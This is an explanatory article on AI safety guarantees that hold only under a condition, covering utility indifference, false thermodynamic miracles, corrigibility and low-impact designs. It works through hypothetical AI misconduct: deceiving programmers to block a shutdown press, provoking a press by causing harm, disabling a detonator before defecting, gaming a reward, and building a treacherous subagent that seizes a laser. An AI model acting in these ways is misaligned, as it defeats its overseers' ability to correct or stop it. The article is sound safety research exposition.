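# AI safety guarantees that hold only under a condition, and what happens when the condition is false

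## What does a safety guarantee with a condition leave open?

In AI safety, a conditional guarantee is a claim of the form "if C holds, the system behaves safely". C can be any event or assumption, such as that a second AI stays off, that nobody reads the system's messages, or that users make the kinds of requests the developers tested. Guarantees about engineered objects often take this form. For example, a bridge is safe up to a stated load. The covered case includes every situation where C is true, and the uncovered case includes all the others.

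The problem became a research topic because of a design whose safety depends unusually heavily on its condition. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) looked for a way to make a powerful AI leave the world much as it would have been with the AI off. Such an AI would not deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, because saving the planet is a very large change. So they split the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate for aiming a laser, and Bob supplies the y-coordinate. Alice's objective counts only the worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it has no y-coordinate, so a correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing. Bob's objective likewise counts only the worlds in which Alice is off. In reality both AIs are on, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

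For Alice, the condition C is that Bob is off. Alice is guaranteed to have low impact if C is true, but the plan works only because Bob is on.

In *The President didn't die*, Armstrong explains that designers who could define "nice" behaviour would require it whether or not condition C holds. The difficulty arises when they have no such definition and know only that the AI behaves nicely under C.

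### What the "if" requires

A policy is a rule that takes each observation an AI might make to an action. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the objective favours. The expected utility of a policy π is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is under that policy:

EU(π) = Σ P(outcome | π) × u(outcome)

An AI that maximises expected utility follows whichever policy scores highest. The guarantee is separate from that objective. It requires the policy to behave safely in every situation where the condition C is true.

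If C is false, any behaviour is consistent with the guarantee, because the guarantee restricts the AI only when C is true. The AI could sit still, finish its task or attack Bob without violating it.

This is the "if" of propositional logic, which differs from the "if" of everyday English. Adams (1965) argued in *The Logic of Conditionals* that the standard logical treatment leads to fallacies when people apply it to ordinary conditionals. Someone who hears "if Bob is off, Alice is safe" will probably form a good general opinion of Alice. The logical version doesn't support that opinion, because if C never holds, "if C, Alice is safe" and "if C, Alice is dangerous" are both true.

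### Counting the policies

Suppose Alice is a robot that can see Bob. The guarantee covers the observations in which Bob's status lamp is dark, and the designers have decided what Alice does in each of them. The guarantee does not cover the other three observations, in which Alice sees the lamp lit, hears Bob's motor, or receives a message from Bob. In each of these, Alice can send the x-coordinate, wait, shut down, or disable Bob.

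That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 policies. They all act the same in every covered case, so they meet the guarantee equally well, and testing with the lamp dark cannot distinguish them. If disabling Bob is the only harmful action, 27 of the 64 policies never do it, and the other 37 do it after at least one of the three observations. With ten uncovered observations instead of three, there would be more than a million policies.

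The figure of 37 out of 64 is not a probability of harm, because the AI's policy depends on its objective and on how its developers built it. Either of these may heavily favour the harmless policies, but the guarantee does not affect which policy the AI has.

The count also assumes that Alice can tell from its own observations whether Bob is on. If it can't, it has to take the same action either way, but that action can still have different effects in the two cases. Armstrong's post *High impact from low impact, continued* describes how Alice could build a robot that sends the right coordinates if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The robot has to be harmless whenever Bob is off, so the guarantee holds. Alice has taken only one action after one observation, but the guarantee doesn't restrict what the robot does when Bob is on.

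### How much harm the guarantee allows

The same gap has a size. The total probability of harm splits into a covered and an uncovered part:

P(harm) = P(harm given C) × P(C) + P(harm given not C) × P(not C)

The guarantee limits P(harm given C) and is silent about P(harm given not C), which could be as high as 1. Putting in that worst value gives the most that anyone can conclude from the guarantee alone:

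P(harm) ≤ P(harm given C) × P(C) + P(not C)

Suppose the system fails 0.1% of the time when C holds, and C holds 95% of the time. Failures under C then make up 0.001 × 0.95, or 0.095%, of all cases. The guarantee doesn't cover the 5% of cases where C is false, so any of them could cause harm. In total, the guarantee allows harm in up to about 5.1% of cases, and C is false in about 98% of those.

The true figure may be much lower. It is 0.095% if the system is harmless outside C, and the guarantee doesn't determine where the figure falls between 0.095% and the upper limit of 5.1%. The width of that range is exactly P(not C), so cutting the failure rate within C tenfold only lowers the upper limit to 5.0%. Raising P(C) to 99% lowers it to 1.1%.

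The sum matches the "sum of doubts" rule from the study of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Under this rule, the doubt about a conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the parts it rests on. Here the parts are "C holds" (5% doubt) and "the system is safe under C" (0.1%). In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to a seven-component fragment of an argument that an advanced AI system cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks. To reach 95% confidence in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, which they expected to be very hard to reach when a component is a judgement about an uncertain future. The claim that a deployment condition will hold is often a judgement of this kind.

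Barrett and colleagues add that their fragment depends on every one of its claims holding, and that a safety case with several different arguments for the same claim might do better. For a conditional guarantee, the useful extra argument would address what happens when the condition is false.

In Alice's case, the designers intend Bob to be on, so P(C) might be 1%, and the bound then allows harm in up to 99% of cases. Read as a bare conditional, the promise about Alice offers almost no protection in the situation the designers plan to create. Any safety must come from a further argument that Alice would behave the same way with Bob on.

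### Three things "undefined" can mean

Writers on this subject often say that an AI's behaviour is undefined when condition C is false. The word "undefined" can describe three separate situations, which need different fixes.

When the condition of a safety guarantee is false, the system's behavior is sometimes still definite, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. For example, *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the assertion P, called the precondition, is true before program Q starts, then R will be true when Q finishes. If P is false at the start, P{Q}R implies nothing about the result, although the program's text still determines what the machine does.

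Hoare's example of overflow shows how much this leaves open. A toy computer whose only integers are 0, 1, 2 and 3 could handle 3 + 1 in three ways. In one design, the result does not exist and the program never completes. In another, the result is 3, the largest integer. In a third, the count wraps round to 0. All three designs satisfy the same basic axioms of arithmetic, so those axioms cannot be used to prove which of these will happen. Hoare wrote that a programmer who relies on one of the designs must state it explicitly among the preconditions.

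A guarantee can also depend on an unstated condition. Hoare proved a small division program correct with no precondition. The program subtracts the divisor repeatedly until the remainder is smaller than the divisor, so it runs forever if the divisor is zero. The proof is still valid because the notation includes a tacit "provided that the program terminates", which is false when the divisor is zero.

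In other designs the objective itself is silent. If utility takes the same constant value k in every uncovered world, and nothing the AI does changes whether C holds, then

EU(π) = P(C) × E[u given C, π] + P(not C) × k

The second term is the same for every policy, so all 64 of Alice's policies tie, and something else has to break the tie, perhaps the order in which a search procedure lists its options. This is absent optimisation pressure, as opposed to bad optimisation pressure, where the objective ranks harmful outcomes above safe ones. An objective can still rank outcomes that the guarantee doesn't cover. For example, an AI built to make as many paperclips as possible may have a guarantee that covers only C, while its objective still ranks every uncovered outcome by the number of paperclips. Armstrong and Levinstein describe Alice as indifferent or nearly indifferent to worlds where Bob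 is on. If she is only nearly indifferent, and no other preference competes, her faint remaining preference decides her choice as fully as a strong one would.

A condition with probability zero also creates a mathematical problem. The probability of an event A given C is P(A and C) divided by P(C). If P(C) is zero, this is zero divided by zero, so an instruction to maximise expected utility given C is undefined. Armstrong and Levinstein face this problem because their measure of low impact compares the world given that the AI is on with the world given that it is off. If the AI were certain to come on, probabilities given that it is off would be undefined. They therefore send the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. A tiny chance is enough because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely its condition is, as long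 as the condition's probability is above zero.

Armstrong and Levinstein say that if two robots could see each other, each would have to act as if the other were inactive while watching it move. They say each would arrive at complicated explanations for what it sees, and the robots' behaviour would probably become undefined. As long as some far-fetched explanation keeps the probability of C above zero, the expectation exists and each robot may have a definite policy. Its behaviour is then undefined in the sense that the designers cannot predict it and their promise does not cover it. The calculation would involve division by zero only if what a robot saw ruled out C altogether.

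### Three ways to read "if C"

An AI that acts on the supposition that C is true also needs to know how to suppose it. It might update on C as evidence, as though it had learned that C is true. It might suppose that an outside intervention makes C true without changing anything that happened beforehand, which the literature on causation writes as do(C). Or it might keep its ordinary beliefs and place value only on worlds where C holds. Armstrong and Levinstein note the difference between the first two in a footnote and choose the first, ordinary conditional probability, for simplicity.

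The choice can change what the AI does. Suppose the power grid fails on 1% of days, and Bob is always off on those days. On other days, Bob is off 1% of the time for maintenance. Alice must choose between mains power and a battery before knowing anything about today's grid. Mains power scores 10 if the grid works and 0 if it fails. The battery scores 8 either way.

If Alice updates on "Bob is off", a grid failure becomes a likely explanation. Bob is off on 1.99% of days, and the grid has failed on 1% of days, so the chance of a failure given that Bob is off is about 50%. Mains power then has an expected score of about 5, and Alice should choose the battery. If Alice instead supposes that an engineer switches Bob off, she has no new evidence about the grid, so the chance of a failure stays at 1%. Mains power then has an expected score of 9.9, and Alice should choose the mains.

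Engineers who test Alice by unplugging Bob are testing the second supposition. Even if the results are excellent, the engineers may learn little about how Alice behaves on days when Bob shuts down without being unplugged, half of which are days with no power.

Designers can make the two readings agree by choosing C carefully. In *JFK was not assassinated*, Armstrong discusses an AI that answers questions while supposing that nobody will ever read its answer. The supposition should change what the AI expects of the future without changing what it believes about the past, so P(B given C) should be about equal to P(B) for every earlier event B. Armstrong's designs therefore make C depend on noisy wires and quantum events, which have no informative causes. If a random device alone decided whether Bob is off, learning that Bob is off would reveal nothing about the grid, and the mains would be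 the recommended choice under both readings.

In the original example, the reading in terms of value leads to the same choice as updating. Alice correctly believes that Bob is on about 98% of the time. But utility is constant in the worlds where Bob is on, so those worlds don't affect her choice. In the remaining worlds, the grid has failed about half the time, so Alice chooses the battery without believing anything false.

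This agreement depends on Alice being unable to affect Bob. If the constant is 0, Alice on battery power scores 8 when Bob is off and 0 when Bob is on, so it gains by turning Bob off if it can reach Bob's switch. If the constant is 20, it gains by keeping Bob on. The constant makes Alice indifferent among the uncovered worlds, but Alice can still prefer a covered world to an uncovered one, or the reverse.

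## How can an AI be made to act as if an event will happen?

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes several ways to attach a condition to an AI's goal. Each makes a fairly simple change to the AI's reward, so designers can use it even if the reward is too complex for them to understand. Several of the changes leave the AI with nothing to gain by causing or preventing some event. Because they remove the motive to interfere instead of blocking attempts, they should still work on an AI far more capable than the people controlling it.

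### Indifference to a detonator

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI whose makers don't fully know its motives. A guard sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI at the first hint of defection. A very intelligent AI that wants to defect will first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. If the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would probably skip that step, because a simpler plan has fewer ways to fail.

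The makers could get this result by giving destruction the same utility as successful defection. But they would need to know how much utility the AI places on defection, and if they knew that, they could simply set it to zero. Armstrong's method doesn't need this knowledge. Suppose that pressing the button starts a quantum measurement, and that nearly every result fires the explosives. Let C be the rare result that doesn't. For any history h up to the measurement, U(C, h) is the average utility the AI expects after h if C occurs, and U(not C, h) is the average if it doesn't. A new utility function v changes only the worlds where C fails:

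v(w) = u(w), if C holds in world w

v(w) = u(w) − U(not C, h) + U(C, h), if C fails in world w

When C fails, u averages U(not C, h). The formula subtracts that average and adds U(C, h), so v averages U(C, h), as it does when C holds. The AI's choices before the measurement therefore don't depend on how likely C is, and the AI plans as though C were certain.

Suppose successful defection is worth 100 to the AI, cooperation 40 and destruction 0. The AI can cut the detonator's wires, which reduces its utility by 5. If the wires are intact, the explosives fire 99% of the time. Under u, defecting openly is worth 1 and cutting the wires first is worth 95, so the AI cuts the wires. Under v, defecting openly is worth 100, because the compensation makes the worlds where the AI is destroyed worth as much as the others. The AI therefore defects without touching the wires, and 99% of the time the guard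 destroys it.

A drawback of the change is that the detonator no longer deters the AI. If nobody could cut the wires, an AI following u would cooperate, since 40 is better than 1, but an AI following v would still defect.

Armstrong points out that humans probably couldn't sort all possible worlds by their histories, so the AI would have to do it, which could be dangerous. If the makers have a simplified version of the AI's utility function that they can understand, they can use it as a partial check by testing whether the two results of the measurement have equal average utility. Another risk is that an AI that redesigns itself might keep the compensation in place but raise the value of defecting in worlds where the measurement never happens.

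### The false thermodynamic miracle

A simpler design replaces compensation with a constant. A signal travels down a wire through a noisy gas. Almost certainly it arrives intact, but there is a tiny chance that the gas molecules happen to move in a way that erases the signal and writes another in its place. Armstrong calls this a thermodynamic miracle. Let C be the event that it happens. The AI's utility is u in worlds where C holds, and a constant K in all other worlds, so the expected utility of a policy π splits into the same two parts as before:

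EU(π) = P(not C) × K + P(C) × E[u given C, π]

Take any two policies, π₁ and π₂, and assume that the AI can't affect C. P(C) and P(not C) are then the same under both policies, so the terms with K cancel when one expected utility is subtracted from the other:

EU(π₁) − EU(π₂) = P(C) × (E[u given C, π₁] − E[u given C, π₂])

Because P(C) is positive, multiplying by it doesn't change how the policies rank, so the policy that maximises EU(π) also maximises E[u given C, π]. If P(C) is one in a million and π₁ is better than π₂ by 5 points under C, its advantage in expected utility is 0.000005 points. π₁ still ranks higher, because the choice of policy doesn't affect utility when C is false.

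The derivation assumes exact arithmetic. A program that stores 16 significant digits would lose a difference of 10⁻³⁰ when adding it to a K of 1,000. The derivation works for any K, so K can be set to 0 to avoid this problem.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proved the same result for an agent that makes a series of observations and choices, and they call the effect "effective disbelief". Their proof requires C to be "unriggable", which means that after any history, the agent's choice of policy doesn't change C's probability. An agent with accurate beliefs that gets a constant reward when C fails then behaves exactly like an agent that believes C can't fail.

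Designers can make the AI act as if it believed different things by connecting the wire to different devices. Suppose they send a code of 100 binary digits down the wire to a second AI, which starts only if it receives exactly that code. In the worlds that count for the first AI, the gas has replaced the code with random digits, which match the original with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. So the first AI acts as if the second will almost certainly stay off. In reality, the code almost certainly arrives and the second AI starts. The miracle is called "false" because the first AI acts as if it had happened when it hasn't.

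The same effect is possible without a gas. A program gets the AI's probability for each 100-digit binary string, then sends the string with the lowest probability, or the first of these in numerical order if there is a tie. Any string that the AI rates above the others won't be sent, so an accurate AI has to give them all the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The designers then know that the program will send 100 zeros, but the AI can't rate that string as more likely than any other. This version fails if the AI gets around the limits on its computing or doesn't assign exactly equal probabilities. Armstrong thought the gas version was more secure.

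### When the AI can affect the condition

The derivation fails if the AI can change P(C), because the terms with K no longer cancel. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) worked out the consequences for an AI with a shutdown button, where C is the event that nobody presses the button. If nobody presses it, the AI pursues its normal goal. If someone does, the AI scores K for shutting down and less than K for carrying on.

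Suppose the AI can work normally, or it can give up one point of its normal score to make a press less likely or more likely:

| Action | Score if nobody presses | Chance of a press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 20% | 8 + 0.2K |
| Discourage a press | 9 | 10% | 8.1 + 0.1K |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 30% | 6.3 + 0.3K |

If K is below 1, the AI does best by discouraging its programmers from pressing the button, for example by deceiving them. If K is above 17, it does best by provoking them to press it. Soares and colleagues warn that such an AI might deliberately cause harm to frighten its programmers into pressing the button.

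The safe range for K depends on how many points the AI loses by manipulation. If it loses 1 point, any K between 1 and 17 is safe. If it loses 0.1 points, the range shrinks to between 9.1 and 10.7. If it loses nothing, the only safe value is exactly 10, the AI's score if nobody presses the button. Soares and colleagues therefore set K to the best score available without a press.

A fixed K soon becomes wrong as the AI's expectations change. If the AI has a setback and can now expect only 6 points from its normal work, a K of 10 gives it a reason to get the button pressed. The post *Utility vs Probability* gives another example, in which C depends on a coin flip. The AI may value heads and tails equally on average, but prefer tails after learning that someone it dislikes has bet on heads. The compensation therefore has to make the two cases equally valuable to the AI after every history that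 could come before the event. Armstrong's formula for v does this by using averages that depend on h. Those averages come from the AI's own probability estimates, so designers can't calculate the compensation from outside the way they can calculate a constant.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate compensation with a robot that works at a concert, first at the door and later at the bar. At the door, its job is to give wristbands to customers who are old enough to drink. It loses a point each time it asks for ID. Humans check 1% of customers, and the robot loses a point for each mistake they find. At the bar, it gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses a point for each one it serves to someone without. Half the customers are old enough to drink, and two-thirds of all customers look their age.

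If the robot were rewarded only for its job at the door, it would give wristbands to the customers who look old enough. But if its reward is the total from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks. It then earns about 0.99 points per customer, instead of about 0.50 for judging by appearance. The bar reward was meant to depend on whether customers have wristbands, and the robot has manipulated that condition.

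The fix is to give the robot a corrective reward when it changes jobs. This adds whatever the robot could still have expected from its old reward and subtracts whatever it expects from the new one. The robot then gains nothing from extra wristbands, because the correction cancels the profit it expects from drinks. It goes back to judging customers by appearance at the door, and at the bar it still serves anyone with a wristband. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent could delete the correction without losing any expected reward, so the agent has no motive to keep it. They suggest making the correction slightly incomplete, which would give the agent a small reason to preserve it.

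Compensation can also go wrong if the AI controls the event that triggers it. Suppose the AI receives compensation whenever someone presses its shutdown button, so that it always plans as if nobody will. It buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. In the worlds where nothing presses the button, the AI has won the lottery, so it values the plan as if the jackpot were certain. Basing compensation on a random event that the AI can't influence prevents this. For example, the shutdown signal could pass through a noisy gas, and compensation could depend on whether the gas blocks it. The AI can still get the button pressed, but it can't make the gas's behaviour depend on a lottery.

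Soares and colleagues wanted a utility function that would make an AI shut down when asked, neither cause nor prevent the pressing of its shutdown button, build only subagents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. They did not have one that met all these requirements.

### Low impact

Indifference settles which worlds count. Designers still need an objective for those worlds, and a harmful objective would be just as harmful there. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest an objective that penalises the AI for changing the world:

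U = u − μR

Here u scores how well the AI does its task, such as filtering spam, R is a penalty for impact, and μ sets how much the penalty matters. u has an upper limit that the AI can easily come close to, because otherwise the AI might accept a huge penalty for an even larger gain in u.

R can't be based on comparing every detail of the world with the AI on and off, because even the AI's presence moves some atoms. One option is to describe the world by billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds with the same measurements count as the same world. R is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one set of measurements. An AI that took over the world would presumably change many of these measurements.

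That version of R can miss large changes. With billions of measurements, any one set is extremely unlikely, so an AI could move the world into completely different sets and still have an R close to zero, provided it didn't make any single set likely. Armstrong and Levinstein say that "softer" versions of the maximum could also work. A version that added up the changes would detect these changes.

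They also consider defining impact by how easy it is to detect. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. An AI's impact would be measured by how much data about the future an ideal reasoner needs before the evidence favours either "the AI was on" or "the AI was off" over the other by a factor of ten. Needing less data would mean the impact was greater.

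Whichever measure they use, designers have to choose μ. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Suppose the AI can do nothing, do a modest job or take over the world. Doing nothing has u = 0 and R = 0, the modest job has u = 0.5 and R = 0.1, and taking over has u = 1 and R = 1. The AI then chooses the modest job for any μ between about 0.56 and 5, so designers who lower μ gradually have a wide range of values at which they can stop.

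But the modest job could have an R of 0.6, because people who can tell that the AI did anything at all may report and discuss it, and the news could affect economic policy and the future of AI. The AI would then do nothing when μ is above 1 and take over when μ is below 1, so the modest job would never be its best choice. Armstrong and Levinstein say that designers might lower μ a million times with no result, then skip past the safe range into the dangerous one on the next step. In some cases, there may be no safe range.

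A different approach is to permit one kind of impact. The penalty, R, could ignore the contents of the AI's message, which would block other routes of influence but leave the message as dangerous as before. Another version uses a list of a thousand stocks. The AI recommends one if it is on, and a random device does so if it is off. A year later, the owners announce whether that stock outperformed all the others. R compares the two cases only when the announcement is favourable, so the AI may make success more likely, but a successful world with the AI on should look like one where the random device got lucky. The device would get lucky one time in a thousand, so such a world shouldn't be especially strange.

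### Two AIs and one asteroid

The asteroid design allows a large effect without permitting any single AI to cause it. Suppose Alice and Bob each fail to start 1% of the time, independently of each other. There are four possible cases:

| AIs that are on | Probability | Coordinates the laser receives | Result | Counts for Alice | Counts for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 98.01% | x and y | Hit | No | No |
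| Alice only | 0.99% | x | Miss | Yes | No |
| Bob only | 0.99% | y | Miss | No | Yes |
| Neither | 0.01% | None | Miss | Yes | Yes |

Alice's impact penalty compares the world where only Alice is on with the world where neither AI is on. The laser misses in both, so sending correct coordinates adds nothing to her penalty. Bob's penalty works the same way. Both AIs therefore send correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid about 98% of the time. If the designers cut each AI's failure rate to 0.1%, that rises to 99.8%. Neither AI changes its choice, because each ignores the worlds where both are on, which are the ones that became more likely.

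The penalty still applies to anything dangerous that would also happen with Bob off. If Alice escaped and took over the world, the two worlds the penalty compares would look very different. The penalty doesn't cover harm that depends on Bob being on, such as harm done by the robot in *High impact from low impact, continued*. The plan also assumes that neither AI can watch the other working.

Readers of the original proposal found two more weaknesses. One reader pointed out that the laser might get the right y-coordinate from another source even if Bob is off. Alice's x-coordinate would then help save the planet in a world where her impact counts, and that impact would be large. The design therefore needs the missing coordinate to be very hard to guess or obtain elsewhere.

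Another reader noticed that Alice counts only the worlds where the asteroid hits Earth. In those worlds, harm that would appear only after the collision hardly counts as impact, because the asteroid would have destroyed everything anyway. For example, Alice could fund more computing hardware with a Ponzi scheme, as long as no investor asked for their money back before the collision. But the laser actually saves the planet, so the investors lose their savings.

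Most tasks don't divide as neatly as a pair of coordinates, but a commenter proposed a version for any yes-or-no question, Q. The designers also choose an unimportant yes-or-no question, H, that the AIs can solve but humans can't, and that is equally likely to have either answer. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The "exclusive or" (XOR) of two answers is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first AI outputs Q XOR H, acting as if the second AI's output will be a coin flip. The second AI outputs H, acting as if the first AI's output will be a coin flip.

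If Q is 1 and H is 0, the outputs are 1 and 0. They differ, so their XOR is 1, which is the answer to Q. If H is 1 instead, the outputs are 0 and 1, and the result is still 1. The two copies of H always cancel:

(Q XOR H) XOR H = Q

No one can learn anything about Q from either output alone, because H makes the first AI's output equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second AI's output has nothing to do with Q. If the other output were a coin flip, the combined answer would be random too, so each AI can answer correctly with little impact. This depends on the answer to H staying secret, because anyone who knew it could work out the answer to Q from the first AI's output alone.

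### Would a capable AI see through it?

One reader objected that a capable AI would realise its designers might be tricking it in this way, and would send the wrong coordinate if it thought this likely enough. Another worried that such an AI might get rid of humans so that nobody could trick it into having a large impact.

These objections apply to an AI that cares about its impact in every world and has only been told that Bob is off. If it suspects a lie, the worlds where Bob is on affect its decision. In the actual design, Alice doesn't need to believe anything false. It can read the plans, expect the laser to hit, and still send the correct x-coordinate, because the worlds where Bob is on don't affect its choice.

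*Utility vs Probability* shows more generally that a change in utilities can have exactly the same effect on behaviour as a change in beliefs, provided the AI can't affect C. Suppose C has a probability of 25%. Compared with action B, action A gains 6 points if C holds and loses 3 if it doesn't. On average, A is worse by 0.75 points:

0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 3 = −0.75

Doubling the odds of C from 1:3 to 2:3 raises its probability to 40%, and A becomes better by 0.6 points. If the designers instead leave the probability at 25% and double the 6 points to 12, A becomes better by 0.75 points. The AI chooses A either way. The second advantage is 1.25 times the first, and this ratio is the same for every pair of actions, so the two AIs always make the same choices. Multiplying the utilities in the uncovered worlds by zero has the same effect as making C certain. The post argues for changing utilities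 rather than beliefs because false beliefs are dangerous and may not be stable, since an AI could correct them as it learns more.

Such an AI can have accurate beliefs and still make bad choices. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent whose reward is constant if a coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't change its reward. Alice would likewise stake everything it owned on Bob being off, even though it knew it would almost certainly lose.

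A reader also asked why the design needs two coordinates if designers can already make an AI act against the evidence. Armstrong answered that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact on the world" is hard to define. Low impact seemed easier to define, and a false belief much easier still, so he hoped to get that result by combining them.

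## What does such an AI do when it sees that the event has not happened?

The asteroid design fails if Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other, because each has to act as if the other were off even though it can see the other moving. Armstrong and Levinstein thought such robots probably wouldn't go on aiming the laser while keeping their impact low.

For Alice, C is still the condition that Bob is off. What Alice does on seeing Bob move depends on how the designers wrote C into its objective, and on whether the sight rules C out completely:

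| After Alice sees Bob move | Alice maximises expected utility given C | Alice's utility is constant when C is false |
|---|---|---|
| C has zero probability | Expected utility given C doesn't exist | Every action ties |
| C has a tiny probability | Alice acts on the explanations that best fit C | Alice makes the same choices |

### When the evidence rules C out

Suppose Alice's model of the world contains no way for Bob to be off and moving. If Alice sees Bob move, and we call this evidence e, then P(C and e) is zero. If Alice maximises expected utility given C, its calculation divides zero by zero, so the theory doesn't determine an action. What Alice does next depends on its program, which might stop with an error. In standard computer arithmetic, zero divided by zero gives the value "not a number", and testing whether this value is greater than any other gives false. A program that starts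 with the first action on a list, and switches only when it finds a higher score, would therefore keep the first action.

A zero of this kind usually means the designers left something out, such as the chance of a faulty camera. Rounding can also cause it, because the most common computer format can't represent positive numbers smaller than about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

If Alice's utility is instead a constant K whenever C is false, Alice doesn't need to divide by anything, but once Alice sees that C is false, every action has the same expected utility, K.

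Stopping and carrying on are both worth K to an AI in this position, so its objective doesn't favour stopping. A reader of *False thermodynamic miracles*, the post that set out the noisy-gas design, had guessed that the AI would stop or go into standby because its actions could no longer do any good.

### When C keeps a tiny probability

An AI that allows for mistakes in its own senses will rarely lower its probability for the event to zero. Suppose Bob is off 1% of the time, and Alice always sees Bob moving when Bob is on. If Bob is off, Alice could still see it moving because of a hallucination caused by a fault in Alice's vision system, or because a hoaxer is moving Bob's body by remote control. Given C, the probability of a hallucination is 1 in 100,000 and that of a hoax is 1 in 1,000,000. Both explain what Alice sees equally well.

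When Alice sees Bob move, its estimate of the chance that Bob is off should fall from 1% to about 1 in 9 million:

0.01 × (0.00001 + 0.000001) / 0.99 ≈ 0.00000011

Alice's choices depend on the probabilities given C, though, and there the two explanations compete only with each other:

P(hallucination given C and e) = 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.000001) ≈ 91%

So Alice correctly believes that Bob is almost certainly on, but plans as if there were a 91% chance that Alice is hallucinating and a 9% chance that Alice is facing a hoax.

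Now suppose Bob is standing between Alice and the laser. Compared with going around, driving straight ahead gains Alice 1 point if nothing is there and loses 5 points if something is. Alice's expected gain from driving straight ahead is

10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 5 ≈ 0.45

so Alice drives into Bob.

Suppose hallucinations that include touch as well as sight are a hundred times rarer, at 1 in 10 million. The collision then raises the probability of a hoax given C from 9% to 91%. Alice moves from one false explanation, hallucination, to another, a hoax, though most observers would take the collision as further proof that Bob is on. Alice might now avoid its engineers in case they are the hoaxers.

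The example also suggests why the robots might stop aiming the laser. A robot that plans as if it were hallucinating can't rely on what it sees of the laser either, so it might look for a repair shop first.

To predict any of this, the designers would need to know how Alice's model ranks very unlikely explanations against each other. They would have little reason to check, because these explanations hardly affect an ordinary AI's choices. Another reader of *False thermodynamic miracles* raised this problem. Strong evidence against C might leave only strange hypotheses in which C is true, such as a demon deceiving the AI, and the AI might then behave erratically. The reply accepted the concern and said it seemed solvable, but gave no solution.

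An AI can run into similar trouble if it supposes that an outside intervention makes C true. The AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed a rule of this kind as an alternative to Armstrong's indifference design for shutdown buttons. Their AI would treat the state of its button as set from outside, with no link to earlier events. If the engineers always pressed the button after an alarm, the AI would have to treat the alarm and the press as a coincidence. Researchers suspected that such an AI might misbehave because it gave the actual world a probability of zero, or close to it.

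### Choosing the coincidence in advance

Designers have some control over which explanation the AI acts on. In the noisy-gas design, C is the event that the gas replaces the second AI's starting code with random digits. Those digits could happen to match the original code, so the first AI can see the second one start without concluding that C is false. According to *False thermodynamic miracles*, the first AI then acts as if the gas had erased the code and then rewritten it identically by chance. Under this explanation the second AI is on, so the first AI can trust what it sees.

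If Alice used this version of C, it would stop acting as if Bob were off once it saw Bob move. It would now consider its impact with Bob on, and sending a correct x-coordinate would have a very large impact because it would help save the planet. Alice would probably withhold the coordinate if it hadn't already sent it. The asteroid would then hit Earth, but the impact penalty would still restrain Alice.

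Alice would expect this change of plan from the start, because the code almost always gets through. The expectation doesn't affect its earlier choices, because in nearly all the worlds where Alice changes its plan, the gas did nothing unusual and so its utility is constant.

However, a hallucination or a hoax is also a possible explanation. A hundred random binary digits match the code about once in 10³⁰ times. With the figures from the earlier example, a hallucination or a hoax would be more than 10²⁵ times as likely as the coincidence given C, so Alice would go back to planning as if Bob's movements weren't real.

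A ten-digit binary code would work better here. Random digits would match it once in 1,024 times, and once Alice saw Bob move, the probability of a coincidence would be about 99%. The drawback is that before seeing anything, Alice would act as if Bob had a 1 in 1,024 chance of starting, instead of 1 in 10³⁰. Alice's impact penalty would then include a small chance of saving the planet, which might be enough to stop it from sending the coordinate.

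A reader of the post suggested using compensation instead of a constant. The designers would send a single digit, 1 for "on", which noise would occasionally turn into 0. Until the digit arrived, the AI would act as if it were going to be 0. Once the AI saw a 1, no later action could change the compensation, so the AI would pursue its original utility function, u, in the world it saw. This avoids both the tie and the far-fetched explanations. The reply agreed that the idea seemed to work. However, when C is false, the AI is then only as safe as u makes it. In the detonator example from 2010, the makers added compensation because they didn't know what u would lead the AI to do.

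### A robot that finds out for itself

Sealing Alice in a room stops it from seeing Bob, but Alice might still build a subagent (a program or machine that keeps acting on its own) that can see Bob. *High impact from low impact*, the post that first described the asteroid plan, warns that a subagent could behave well if Bob is off and "completely crazily" if Bob is on.

Suppose Alice can build one of two robots. The careful robot delivers the correct x-coordinate whether or not Bob is on. The treacherous robot first checks on Bob. If Bob is off, it delivers the coordinate, and if Bob is on, it takes over the laser for its own purposes. Both robots do the same thing when Bob is off, so both are worth, say, 10 points to Alice in those worlds. Alice's utility is K in all the others, so its expected utility is the same for either robot:

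0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × K

The impact penalty doesn't separate them either. Armstrong and Levinstein give a more extreme example, in which nothing happens if C is true and a nuclear war starts if C is false. Given C, there is no impact.

A small difference in points could break the tie in favour of the treacherous robot. Suppose the careful robot needs extra testing, which loses Alice 0.1 points in the worlds where Bob is off. Alice would then choose the treacherous robot, however much damage it would do with Bob on.

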